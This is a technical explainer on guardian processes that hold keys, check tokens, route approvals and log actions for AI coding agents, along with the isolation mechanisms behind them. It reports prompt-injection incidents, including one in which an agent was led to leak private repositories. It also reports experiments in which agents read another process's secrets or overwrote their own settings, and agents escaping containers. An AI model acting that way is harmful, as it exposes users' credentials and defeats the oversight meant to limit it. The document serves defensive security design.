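# Guardian processes for AI agents: holding keys, checking tokens, routing approvals and keeping audit logs

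## What a guardian process is and why agents are kept away from keys

A guardian process is a small trusted program that runs alongside an AI agent but separately from it. It holds keys, checks access tokens, sends risky requests to a person for approval, and writes a log that the agent cannot alter. The agent must not do any of these things for itself. Researchers published designs of this kind for AI agents in 2026, but the idea that one program should keep a secret and another should use it has had working versions since the 1990s.

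An agent is a language model, the software that lets it act through tools, and everything that software starts. The model itself only produces text. The software scans that text for tool calls, which are structured requests to do something outside the model, such as send an email or run a command. It carries out each request and returns the result to the model as text. A coding agent may use tool calls to read a project's files, run tests, comment on an issue tracker, publish a package, or set up cloud resources (Ganesan, 2026, *Agent Authenticator*). Many of these actions involve an outside service, which requires proof that the caller has permission.

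A process is a running copy of a program with its own memory, which the operating system prevents unrelated processes from reading or changing. A guardian gets this protection by running as a separate process rather than as a module inside the agent's software. The protection can be much weaker when the same user runs both programs.

### Why an agent that can read a key can also reveal it

Key material, or a key for short, is any secret value used to decrypt data, sign messages or access a service. This includes passwords and API keys, the long strings that online services issue to programs in place of a password. Many of these are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Other keys come in pairs: the owner signs messages with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

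Developers mostly let agents use the developers' own credentials. Ganesan describes agents inheriting whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, such as an SSH key, a GitHub token, a cloud login or a package registry token. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes the problem as the agent's ability to "both use and reveal the same bearer credential". Ordinary software can also leak a password it holds, but its code determines what it does with the password. A language model's actions depend on the text it reads, much of which was written by strangers.

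Prompt injection is text that steers an agent into following someone else's instructions. It can appear in material the agent reads, such as a bug report, a web page or a software library's documentation. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan summarises, a malicious issue report in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent held a single token that covered every repository the user could reach.

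The agent used that token in the normal way but for the wrong person, and the token never leaked. Hiding it would not have been enough without a check on what each request was for.

Instructing the model to keep its keys secret gives only limited protection. Jin and colleagues note that a manipulated model can leak a credential through tool calls or logs by copying, summarising or transforming it. Whatever subverts the agent may also subvert safeguards inside its own software; the incidents Ganesan describes include coding agents whose controls a hostile project could disable. Agents also start other programs that those safeguards do not monitor, and work too fast for a person to check each step. Taking away every credential would solve the problem but remove most of the agent's usefulness. A guardian is a compromise that lets the agent use a key without holding it.

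### How many keys lie within reach

Some of the best evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. A developer writes an MCP server, a small program that offers tools in a uniform format, and any agent that supports the protocol can call them. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* explains that because the server connects the agent to a system such as a company database, it often has to pass that system a secret.

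In March 2025 MCP added support for OAuth 2.1, a scheme for issuing short-lived tokens with a limited scope (the actions, targets and period for which a token is valid). But not every service supports OAuth. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), many MCP tools therefore require long-term API keys, which often reach the server through insecure configuration files.

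Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, tried to measure how MCP servers handle credentials for the security company Astrix. The study used a language model to read the introductory README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories. About 88% of servers required credentials, 53% relied on static ones (long-lived API keys and personal access tokens that people rarely replace) and 8.5% used OAuth. Servers received 79% of the API keys through environment variables, which are named values given to a program when it starts.

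These percentages describe about 3,600 servers, not the 5,205 that other writers cite, because roughly 30% of the repositories turned out not to contain a real MCP server. Skverer also warns that the language model probably misjudged some of the yes-or-no answers behind the 88%, and it could not classify the credentials of another 26.4% of servers. Among those it could classify, static keys outnumbered OAuth by about six to one, a ratio that is probably safer to rely on than the headline figure.

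The Nx attack of August 2025 showed how hostile code can steal keys stored on the machines where it runs. Nx is a JavaScript build tool with around six million weekly installs. As Choda recounts, attackers stole the project's publishing token and used it to put malicious versions on npm, the registry for JavaScript packages. Code that ran on installation searched each machine for tokens, SSH keys and cloud credentials, then uploaded what it found to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

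In *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025), GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reported 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories that the attackers used for uploads. GitGuardian reasonably treated each repository as one compromised system. The finding is usually summarized as credentials from 1,079 developer machines, but nobody counted machines. About half the secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them. Two days later, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed 82,901 more secrets.

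The malware also tried to use AI tools it found on victims' machines. It did so on 366 systems, and 95 produced the inventory file it requested. GitGuardian attributes many of the 271 failures to models that refused, some of them explicitly, though some attempts may have failed for more mundane reasons. A defence that fails about a quarter of the time is not reliable enough to protect a publishing key. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* describes how the malware also took environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens directly, so the attackers hardly needed the AI tools. The Nx attack used ordinary malware, and it is better evidence of where keys are kept than of what prompt injection can do.

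GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports a broader count of 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to code) during 2025, 34% more than the year before. The count is only loosely relevant to agents, because most of those leaks presumably didn't involve one. Public commits also grew by 43%, according to GitGuardian's press release (2026), so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

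GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files, and Ganesan reports that 2,117 of them were valid. About 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets. This was twice the baseline rate, though GitGuardian says human mistakes may have caused some of the leaks. GitGuardian also examined machines compromised in another attack, Shai-Hulud 2, and found more than ten secrets on 44% of them. Over half of those machines were automated build servers, not personal computers. Of the valid secrets GitGuardian detected in 2022, 64% still worked in 2026.

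These counts leave little doubt that keys are commonly stored in files and environment variables that other programs on the machine, including agents, can read. But they don't measure how often agents have given away keys, and they come from companies that sell products for managing credentials.

### The four duties and the role's other names

Ganesan traces the incidents to four kinds of failure. Credentials lay where the agent could read them. Safeguards ran inside the agent. Tokens permitted far more than the task required. Services could not distinguish the agent's actions from its owner's, and nothing tied an action to the person who had authorised it. A guardian addresses all of these from one place outside the agent:

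- It holds the keys. The agent requests an action, and the guardian uses the key for it.
- It checks the token that comes with each request and applies a policy, the rules by which it allows a call, refuses it or asks a person.
- It puts certain calls on hold and sends them to an approver, the person who decides.
- It records each request and its outcome in a log that the agent has no means of editing.

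Suppose a coding agent asks to publish a new version of a software package. The Nx attack began with a stolen token for this action, so the guardian process performs all four of its duties when handling the request.

A guardian process goes by several names. Jin and colleagues, who have built a prototype, call theirs a broker. Ganesan calls it an authenticator and offers a design that nobody has fully built yet. "Gateway" and "supervisor" are also common. Some developers use "guardian" for an AI model that reviews another agent's requests, but a guardian process is ordinary software that applies fixed rules.

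### The reference monitor

The usual standard for judging such a program comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Until then the main defence had been to keep outsiders off the machine, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who was authorised to be on it and could write and run any program. Similarly, an agent under prompt injection has legitimate access, can often run arbitrary code, and may be acting for somebody else.

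Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor: the principle that every attempt by a program to reach another program, a piece of data or a device must pass a check against a list of what the user may do. One can picture the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, the things they might reach along the top, and the permitted operations (read, write, execute) in the cells. Whatever hardware and software performs the check has to meet three requirements:

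- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Nobody can bypass it. If some programs may skip the check, Anderson reasons, then those programs have become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson showed how a real system fell short. On the HIS 635 computer, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, a program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, and most of GCOS III ran with that confinement switched off, so programs had a way round the check. GCOS III could not count as the monitor itself because, with its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson pointed to the number of successful test break-ins as evidence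 that the system could be tampered with.

Jin and colleagues describe their broker as a reference monitor, and the three requirements for a reference monitor apply fairly directly to guardians. The requirement that agents can't bypass it is probably the easiest to break by accident. If a copy of the publishing token remains in a forgotten configuration file, the agent can reach the registry without going through the guardian, and the guardian's rules won't apply to those requests.

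The guardian should be small, but each duty adds code to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Jin and colleagues include the broker, the policy engine, the secret store and the audit system in theirs. They also assume that the operating system isolates processes correctly and that the attacker has no administrator rights.

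Anderson stated that the principle assumes the system has correctly identified each user, someone protects the machine and its communications, and the hardware works. It also takes the list of permissions as given, so a reference monitor with a carelessly written list would have let through every step of the 2025 GitHub incident.

### Older programs that kept keys apart

SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and a user can prove their identity to it by signing data with a private key. The program ssh-agent, which was in use by 1996, keeps such keys in the memory of a separate process. When the user logs in somewhere, the SSH client sends the data that needs signing through a socket, a local channel between processes, and receives the signature back. The "agent" in ssh-agent is the keeper of the keys, so it is a forerunner of the guardian process, not of the AI agent. The 2014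 edition of OpenBSD's *SSH-AGENT(1)* manual states: "The agent will never send a private key over its request channel." The 2025 edition warns that the administrator account, or another program running as the same user, can easily abuse the socket. An AI agent that runs under its owner's account is such a program.

Cox, Grosse and colleagues (2002) extended the idea to every service a user might log in to in *Security in Plan 9*. Plan 9 was a research operating system from Bell Labs, and its key-holding program, factotum, handled the whole login exchange. A mail program and a mail server only passed messages between the user's factotum and the server's. Cox and colleagues rejected putting the security code in a shared library because a library occupies the same memory as the program that uses it.

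Factotum stored each key with a text description of the protocol, server and user it was for, and used that description to select keys. An owner could also mark a key so that each use needed confirmation in a window on the screen. Factotum kept a log too, mainly for debugging. The one exception to its secrecy was that it could disclose a plain password to the requesting program when a protocol needed it. API keys raise the same difficulty today because the secret itself must be sent to the service.

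Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied the separation inside a single program, the OpenSSH server that answers remote logins. They split it into a privileged process, the monitor, and an unprivileged one that handles all the network traffic. When the unprivileged process has to prove the server's identity, it sends the monitor a digest of the exchange and gets back a signature. The interface has no request that returns the key. At each stage of a login the monitor accepts only a few kinds of request, just two at the outset, and shuts down if it receives any other.

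Their line counts bear on Anderson's size requirement. After the split, 17,589 lines of code ran without privilege and 8,391 ran with it, counting outside libraries. The monitor itself made up 900 of the privileged lines. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference within the measurement error. Provos and colleagues also reviewed known security holes in OpenSSH that could give an intruder full control of the machine, and concluded that the split would have contained them. One was in an outside compression library, so auditing OpenSSH's own code could not have found it.

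These programs are less good at handling a requester that has legitimate access but bad instructions. Cox and colleagues recognized that an intruder who got a process running under the owner's identity could not read the keys, but could still have factotum log in to services. They intended its confirmation window for keys where that mattered, such as those to bank accounts. OpenSSH does treat its unprivileged half as possibly hostile, and it can use a short, fixed table of permitted requests because every login follows much the same steps. A coding agent's work doesn't follow a set sequence of steps, so its guardian needs a more flexible way to decide which requests to carry out.

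## How process isolation protects the guardian from the agent

A guardian can enforce its rules only while the agent cannot read the guardian's memory, change its files or shut it down. Not every product is built to provide this isolation. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit applies policies and approvals to agents, but *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) points out that the toolkit's policy engine and the agents share one process boundary. Microsoft chose this design deliberately and describes the toolkit as application-level governance, but nothing separates the policy engine from hostile code that runs inside that process.

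Giving the guardian its own process is the smallest improvement on this. How much it helps depends on which other programs share the guardian's user account, how the operating system is set up, and how thoroughly the guardian checks the messages it receives.

### What a separate process does and doesn't protect

Each process has its own address space, which is the set of memory addresses it can use. The processor translates every address into a location in physical memory, using tables that only the kernel (the core of the operating system) can edit. If the tables have no entry for an address, the access fails. The agent's tables have no entry that leads to the guardian's keys, so it has no address for them, whatever code it runs. To affect anything outside its own memory, the agent has to make a system call, a request to the kernel that the kernel can deny.

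For most system calls, however, the kernel checks the caller's user account, not which program is calling. Two programs running under the same account can open the same files and stop each other. If a developer runs the guardian and the agent from one account, the guardian's memory is private, but the agent can edit its policy file, replace its program file before the next start, and read any key it stores unencrypted on disk.

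Operating systems make an exception to private memory for debuggers, which work by inspecting and altering other processes. Under the most permissive Linux setting, a program may debug nearly any other program run by the same user. Some distributions, including Ubuntu, by default let a program debug only those it started.

Environment variables are even easier to reach, and most MCP servers get their API keys through them. A program normally passes its environment variables to every program it starts, so a tool that an agent runs inherits any credentials among them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, also found that one process could read the environment variables of another process of the same user under all three coding agents they tested (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI). They then asked a language model, working through each agent, to read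 a secret this way. Codex CLI's agent printed the secret in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five. Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time before printing, but nothing in the software required the model to do so.

### What agents lack compared with operating systems

That test was one of thirteen in a broader comparison. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms in 19 groups from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in coding agents. They found none for 65 of them, and only 11 were present in essentially the same form. Another 26 existed as functions, but their protection depended on the model following an instruction or on a check that did not cover every route. Four of the 11 are protections (hooks that intercept tool calls, separate address spaces, virtualization and sandboxing), and all four act at the boundary between the agent and the host computer.

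The count of 65 missing mechanisms is less certain than it appears. The researchers judged 84 of the 116 mechanisms from their own reading of documentation and design, and "missing" means they found no counterpart. They tested 25 mechanisms by experiment and changed two verdicts, both from missing to partly present. If the untested verdicts changed at the same rate, at least half of the 116 would still be missing. Some missing mechanisms, such as disk quotas, also matter much less to a guardian than others.

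In experiments on three agent products, Li and colleagues found that access checks often belonged to individual tools, so a limit on one tool did not apply to the others. Sub-agents, the helper agents that an agent starts for parts of a task, received the same permissions as their parent. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. In their most permissive mode, all three agents could overwrite their own settings files. The experiments used fixed versions of the products, with no user present and a single model, so some of these details will soon be out of date.

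If checks inside individual tools aren't reliable, the limits have to apply to the agent and all its descendant processes together, and something other than the agent has to set them before the agent starts. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* likewise concludes that a control isn't effective if the agent can decline to use it.

### Closing the gaps on Linux

The most useful single step is to run the guardian under its own user account. The kernel then blocks the agent from debugging the guardian, stopping it or reading its environment variables, unless the agent has administrator rights. File permissions should allow only the guardian's account to read the key file, and only an administrator to change the policy or the guardian's program. The folders that hold these files need protection too, because anyone who can write to a folder can replace the files in it.

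An agent can gain administrator rights indirectly. NVIDIA's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies*, a walk-through for the company's agent-confinement runtime OpenShell, has users add their own account to the group that may control Docker, which runs OpenShell's containers. Membership of that group is roughly equivalent to having administrator rights. OpenShell's management service also runs under the user's account and reads its settings from the user's home folder. An agent inside an OpenShell sandbox gets none of this access, but a second agent that the same developer starts in an ordinary terminal gets all of it.

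An agent running under a separate account loses access to the developer's files, which may be why developers so often do without separate accounts. OpenShell works around this by copying a project into the sandbox, where the agent's changes stay until the developer copies them out.

Some guardians have to share an account with the agent, perhaps because the user can't create another one. On Linux, such a guardian can mark its process as closed to debugging when it starts. The user's other programs then can't read its memory or environment variables, and the kernel won't write its memory to disk after a crash. The system-wide restriction on debugging is weaker because it leaves environment variables readable. Neither setting protects the guardian's files or prevents the agent from stopping the guardian.

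The other Linux tools restrict the agent instead of protecting the guardian. Seccomp lets a process give the kernel a filter, a short program that runs at every system call and can allow the call, refuse it, end the process, or pass the call to another program for a decision. The process can't remove the filter, and any process it starts inherits the filter. A launcher can therefore install a filter that blocks debugging and changes of user identity, and then start the agent. But the filter can check only the call's number and raw arguments. It can't read the file name that an argument points to, so it can't allow one folder and forbid another.

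Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, lets a process give the kernel a list of folders and what it may do in each. The kernel enforces the list on the process and its descendants, which can tighten it later but never loosen it. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate an AI agent* (2026) describes how OpenShell uses Landlock. The policy has a read-only list and a read-write list of paths, and the agent can't access paths on neither list. Changing the lists requires destroying the sandbox and creating a new one. NVIDIA says OpenShell also refuses to create a sandbox in which the agent would run as root, the Linux administrator account.

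Older kernels lack Landlock. On those kernels, OpenShell can be set either to apply whatever the kernel supports or to refuse to start, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best coding agent sandbox that supports kernel-level process isolation?* (2026). Refusing to start is safer for anyone relying on the file rules, because the other option can leave an agent running without them.

macOS has its own kernel-level sandbox, Seatbelt, which Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, class with seccomp and Landlock. OpenShell takes another route on a Mac. Docker Desktop runs a Linux virtual machine there, a simulated computer with its own kernel, and NVIDIA applies Landlock and seccomp inside it. The rules then govern what the agent does within the virtual machine, and what it can reach on the Mac itself depends on what the virtual machine shares.

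### The socket between them and the identity of the caller

The agent still has to send requests to the guardian, usually through a local socket. On Linux and macOS, this socket has a name in the file system, and permissions determine which accounts may connect. The guardian should create the socket in a folder where the agent can't write, so that no other program can impersonate the guardian by creating a socket with the same name.

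When a program connects, the guardian can get the caller's user account, group and process number from the Linux kernel. These come from the kernel's own records, so an ordinary program can't fake them. The guardian should rely on the user account rather than the process number. Once a process ends, the kernel may give its number to another program, and a guardian that looks the number up too late will then identify the wrong one. A process can also pass an open connection to a different program. Recent Linux kernels can give the guardian a handle that always refers to the original process, which solves the problem of reused numbers but not of passed connections.

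Checking which program is calling adds only a little more protection. OpenShell's network rules list the programs that may contact each destination, and OpenShell compares that list with the program file that the kernel reports for the caller. Using an alias for the file therefore doesn't affect the check. But the list in NVIDIA's walk-through includes Python and Node, which will run any script they are given, so the check identifies the interpreter and not the script. It is simpler, and probably safer, to treat everything running under the agent's account as one caller with one set of permissions.

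Some guardians, such as OpenShell's management service, listen on a network port instead, even when the agent is on the same machine. Any local program that can reach the port may try to connect. Unlike with a local socket, the kernel doesn't give the service the caller's user account, so the service has to authenticate callers itself, for instance by requiring a certificate and proof of the matching private key. That key then needs protecting from the agent too.

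After the guardian identifies the caller, it has to read the message, which a hostile agent can fill with anything. This makes the parser, the code that turns the message into a structured request, the part of the guardian most exposed to attack. A bug in it could give the agent control of a process that holds keys, even if the agent and the guardian run under separate accounts. OpenSSH's privileged monitor reduces this risk by accepting only a few kinds of request at each stage of a login. A guardian for a coding agent has to handle many more kinds, but it can still limit message length, reject fields it doesn't recognize and stop waiting for senders that stall.

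The guardian can also leave parsing to a helper process that has no keys and hardly any permissions, and accept only simple, checked values from it. If the agent and guardian exchange messages through shared memory, the guardian should copy each message into its own memory before checking it. Otherwise the agent could change the message after the check.

### Seven boundaries compared

Besides using separate accounts, a developer can put the agent in a container, a group of processes that the kernel limits to its own files, process list and network connections. A small virtual machine also gives the agent its own kernel, which a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, keeps separate from the host's. In a confidential virtual machine, the hardware also protects the virtual machine's memory from the host's software. The table covers only setups where the guardian and the agent are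 on opposite sides of the boundary.

| Boundary | Attacker it stops | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Language-level isolate | Model-written code that can call only the functions provided to it | The language engine and those functions |
| Separate process, same user | Code that tries to use the guardian's memory directly | The kernel, its debugging settings and every other program in the account |
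| Separate user account | Hostile programs with all of the agent's ordinary permissions | The kernel, the file permissions and anything that grants administrator rights |
| Container with seccomp and Landlock | The same programs, which now have fewer files, connections and system calls to work with | The host's kernel, the container software and its settings |
| Small virtual machine | An attacker who controls the kernel that the agent runs on | The hypervisor, the virtual devices and the host |
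| Separate confidential virtual machines | An attacker who controls the agent's kernel and also the host's software | The processor, its firmware and everything in the guardian's virtual machine |
| Separate host | An attacker who controls the agent's entire machine | The guardian's machine, its administrators and the service it offers over the network |

The guardian's parser belongs in the last column of every row, because none of these boundaries can make up for a guardian that mishandles a message. A separate host protects only what is on it. Keys stored there are safe from the agent's machine, but if that machine has an open internet connection, the agent can send data out without going through the guardian.

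During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported agents operating outside their intended boundaries. Abdollahi and colleagues cite escapes from containers and virtual machines. The cases NVIDIA discusses involved long-running agents with reduced model safeguards, unlike ordinary coding assistants, so NVIDIA suggests matching the isolation to the work. It suggests a restricted network and no production credentials for coding with disposable data, and the strongest isolation available with automatic quarantine for testing models without guardrails.

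### Designs that trust the host

IronCurtain, a research prototype of a personal assistant, uses the lightest boundary in the table. The model writes TypeScript programs but can't run commands on the user's machine. The programs run in an isolate of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. An isolate has its own memory, and a program in it can do only what the functions supplied to it allow. Calls to IronCurtain's functions become MCP tool calls, and a trusted process allows each one, refuses it or refers it to a person.

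Credentials stay in the trusted process and in the MCP servers, which run in their own sandbox with limited access to files and the network. The trusted process receives every action as a named function with labelled values, so it can apply rules based on what an action means, such as whether an email's recipient is among the user's contacts. Such rules would be much harder to apply if the guardian saw only raw web traffic.

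The user writes the rules in plain English, and a language model translates them into enforceable policy. Further automated steps generate test cases, compare the policy with the original wording and revise it. The trusted process enforces the final policy even if it contains a mistranslation, which can let the agent do something the user meant to forbid. One set of rules currently covers every task. The developer plans to add narrower rules for each task, so that an agent sorting documents would have no access to email.

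IronCurtain's developer expects harmful tool calls rather than sandbox escapes, and rejects containers for that reason. This is reasonable for an assistant that only calls functions, but not for a coding agent that has to run compilers, test suites and third-party packages, because these are ordinary programs and an isolate can't contain them.

OpenShell is built for such agents and has four components. As Abdollahi and colleagues describe it, users create agents and provide policies and credentials through a gateway. Each agent has a supervisor that checks its outgoing requests, adds credentials and opens the real connections. The agent runs in a sandbox with a broker, a small unprivileged process that starts the agent, catches its socket calls with seccomp and passes them to the supervisor. The broker also applies the Landlock rules. The fourth component, the compute driver, puts the sandbox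 and the supervisor in separate containers or other environments and blocks every network route out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

"Broker" is a confusing name here, since other designs use it for the guardian. In OpenShell, the supervisor and gateway act as the guardian, and the broker runs on the agent's side. An agent that took over the broker could invent requests, but the supervisor would still check them.

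NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier layout in which the supervisor ran inside each sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. An agent that broke out of those restrictions would have been in the same container as the program enforcing them. In NVIDIA's newer description, the supervisor and the real credentials are outside the agent's environment, so the agent would have to get through another boundary or attack the supervisor through the messages they exchange. If the supervisor and the agent run in separate containers on one machine, however, they still share a kernel.

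### A design that doesn't trust the host

Abdollahi and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker. The agent may already control the kernel it runs on, and the host's operating system may be helping the agent. Putting the agent and the guardian in one confidential virtual machine would keep the host out but leave them exposed to each other, so their system, Airlock, gives each its own.

The design uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a set of processor and firmware features that protect a virtual machine's memory from the host. The agent's virtual machine contains the agent, its tools and sub-agents, and OpenShell's broker. The guardian's virtual machine contains the supervisor, the gateway and the compute driver. The agent's machine has two virtual devices, one for sockets and one for files, and the guardian's machine operates both. The agent's machine has no network card or disk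 that it can use independently.

When the agent opens a connection, the broker passes the request to the supervisor, which checks the destination before making the connection from its own side. Every file request also goes to the guardian's side, and the file rules enforced there apply to every process in the agent's machine, including the broker. Landlock rules inside the sandbox can't cover all of those processes.

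Virtual devices normally depend on the host to carry data and notifications. Airlock replaces the host with a region of memory that only the two virtual machines can reach. Before opening it, the firmware checks that each machine has a policy naming the other by a digest of its starting contents. The firmware then removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host and prevents that machine from sharing more. Neither machine can change its policy afterwards. The guardian's machine can obtain an attestation, a signed statement of its starting contents and the machine it is paired with, for an outside party to check. The attestation doesn't show whether the software has been compromised since it started.

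The supervisor always opens the connection to the broker, and the guardian's machine accepts no incoming connections. It treats every request that arrives over the connection as untrusted. Even an agent that controls its whole virtual machine can therefore reach only the destinations the policy allows. It can still misuse those destinations. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude such misuse from their guarantees, along with physical attacks and denial of service. The host can delay or stop either machine, and some covert channels remain.

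Airlock reduces the number of parties a user has to trust, but its guardian isn't small in Anderson's sense. Abdollahi and colleagues wrote about 12,600 lines of code across all the components, 629 of them in the firmware. The guardian's machine also contains a complete Linux kernel, which is far larger, and a serious flaw in that kernel could undo the protection.

A signal sent through Airlock from one virtual machine to another and back took a median of 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 when the host carried it. This shows that Airlock is faster than another way of connecting two virtual machines, but not that it is faster than having no separation. Its socket throughput was 51–70% lower than that of two processes inside one virtual machine. A 64-byte exchange was slightly faster than between those processes, at 30.9 microseconds instead of 35.3, but a 256-kilobyte exchange took more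 than twice as long. Requests to a guardian are mostly short, so the slowdown mainly affects downloads and other bulk transfers. Two containers in the same virtual machine stayed within 13% of the two-process baseline throughout, so a container boundary adds very little overhead by comparison.

File access was no more than 14% slower in most tests. The exception was a test that forced every small write to disk before continuing, where throughput fell by 35%.

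To measure the slowdown a user would notice, the researchers ran 12 benchmark tasks six times each with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Running the agent under Airlock without the audit ledger raised the average time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Time spent on the local machine rose by 33%, but the total rose much less because over 70% of it was spent waiting for the language model. The 7% is a rough figure because the agent didn't take the same steps each time. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner under Airlock, and the network tasks happened to need more steps. The researchers didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

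All the timings come from a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost board whose processor lacks Arm's confidential-computing hardware. The researchers emulated the missing features in software because they could not yet buy a processor that had them. They expect lower overheads on real hardware, partly because it should handle interrupts from network cards and disks more efficiently. Hiding the signals completely from the host will need a newer interrupt controller than the board has. Versions for AMD and Intel processors remain future work and would need those companies' cooperation.

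## Holding keys and letting the agent use them without seeing them

Once the agent can't read the guardian's memory or files, the guardian can hold keys for it. How the guardian should store and use a key depends on which of three kinds the key is.

A decryption key unlocks stored data, such as customer records or the guardian's own collection of API keys. If the key is lost, the data can't be recovered. A signing key is the private half of a key pair. Other people need only its signatures, so the key never has to leave the guardian. A service credential is a password, API key or other bearer token. The guardian has to send the secret itself to the service, and must make sure it goes nowhere else.

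The three kinds also differ in how easily an owner can replace them. A service can issue a new API key, and the owner of a signing key can publish a new public key. But changing a decryption key leaves existing data encrypted under the old one, a problem that envelope encryption greatly reduces.

### Envelope encryption

Envelope encryption means encrypting one key with another. A data key encrypts the record, and a master key encrypts the data key. In Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, the master key stays inside a key service, a separate system that encrypts and decrypts on request. To store a record, a guardian takes four steps:

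1. It generates a random data key.
2. It encrypts the record with that key. Google Cloud recommends AES-256 in Galois/Counter Mode (AES-GCM), a standard cipher that also detects tampering.
3. It sends the data key to the key service, which encrypts ("wraps") it under the master key.
4. It stores the encrypted record and the wrapped data key together, and erases the plain data key.

To read the record, the guardian sends the wrapped data key to the key service, gets the plain data key back, and decrypts the record itself.

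Suppose a guardian has 10,000 one-megabyte records, each encrypted with its own 32-byte data key, and is replacing master key M1 with M2. The key service unwraps each data key with M1 and wraps it again with M2. This processes 320 kilobytes of keys and leaves the 10 gigabytes of encrypted records unchanged. Once every data key is wrapped with M2, the owner can delete M1.

The guardian can re-encrypt data keys without seeing them in plaintext. AWS's *re-encrypt* command decrypts a key and encrypts it again inside Amazon's key service. HashiCorp's *Transit secrets engine*, part of its Vault software for managing secrets, has a similar operation. HashiCorp notes that an almost untrusted process could run it, because the process never gets the plaintext.

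Rotating a master key often affects only future encryption. According to AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys*, Amazon creates new key material and keeps the old material to decrypt existing data. It doesn't change the data keys or re-encrypt any records, so if a data key has leaked, the owner has to encrypt the affected record again under a new data key. Even rewrapping every data key doesn't protect the records if someone has already stolen both the old master key and the wrapped keys, because the data keys inside haven't changed.

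A key should also perform only a limited number of encryptions. HashiCorp follows US government guidance to replace an AES-GCM key before it has performed about 2³² (4.3 billion) encryptions. At 40 million encryptions a day, a key reaches that limit in 107 days, so HashiCorp suggests rotating it every three months. A guardian with a few thousand credentials will stay far below the limit.

Amazon's key service can also tie a wrapped key to a set of non-secret labels and decrypt it only for a caller who supplies exactly the same labels. A guardian could use each record's name as a label, so that if someone swapped two records in storage, decryption would fail instead of returning the wrong one. The labels can appear in logs, so AWS warns against putting anything confidential in them.

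### The first secret at start-up

With envelope encryption, the guardian has one master key to protect instead of thousands of data keys. But it still needs that key, or permission to use it, each time it starts. If the key is in an ordinary file, anyone who copies the disk can decrypt everything. The guardian can get its first secret in four main ways.

wardn, a small open-source program that holds API keys for agents, encrypts them with a key derived from a passphrase. It derives that key with Argon2id, a key derivation function that is slow by design. Argon2id combines the passphrase with 16 random bytes, called a salt, and makes two passes over 19 mebibytes of memory to produce a 256-bit key. The salt prevents an attacker from preparing guesses that work against many users' files, and the memory requirement makes guesses harder to run quickly. Someone who copies the encrypted file can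 still guess a weak passphrase eventually. A person has to type the passphrase after every restart unless wardn reads it from an environment variable, but an agent that can read both the variable and the file can then get every key.

An operating system's keychain can store secrets in encrypted form and unlock them when the user logs in, which saves the user from typing a separate passphrase. Docker keeps credentials for its agent sandboxes in the host's keychain by default. However, other programs in the same account may be able to request the same secrets. macOS can prompt the user before one program reads another's entry, but Linux keychains generally give an unlocked entry to any program in the user's session. The keychain is therefore a reasonable choice only if the agent runs in a sandbox or under another account.

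Many computers have a security chip that can create and use keys internally. The guardian can encrypt its master key so that only this chip can decrypt it, and only if the computer has started with the expected software. Someone who copies the disk then can't decrypt the key on another machine. However, an intruder who has taken over the guardian can use the chip to decrypt the key just as the guardian does, and the decrypted key then sits in ordinary memory.

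The chip protects signing keys better than API keys, because it can make a signature without releasing the key, while an API key has to leave the chip to reach the service. Ganesan bases the Agent Authenticator design on keys that stay in hardware, with a separate scope for each service. The design is modeled on passkeys, which are key pairs that people use to log in instead of passwords.

A guardian on a cloud server can use the identity the provider gives that server to ask a **cloud key service** to unwrap its master key. This leaves no master key on the disk to steal, and an administrator can withdraw permission centrally. But any program that can obtain the server's identity can make the same request, so the operator has to block the agent's access to it. The guardian also can't start while the key service is unreachable.

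For a server that has to restart unattended, the chip or the cloud service is probably better than a passphrase, because a script that supplies a passphrase has to store it somewhere.

### Keys in memory

The guardian has to hold a key unencrypted while using it, unless a chip or key service performs the cryptographic operations. Besides process isolation, three measures reduce the chance that the key leaks from memory.

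Locking a page of memory stops the operating system from moving that page to swap, the disk space used when memory runs short. Without the lock, a key could remain on disk long after the guardian has stopped. Locking doesn't hide the key from an administrator or a debugger, and a computer that hibernates may write all its memory to disk, including locked pages.

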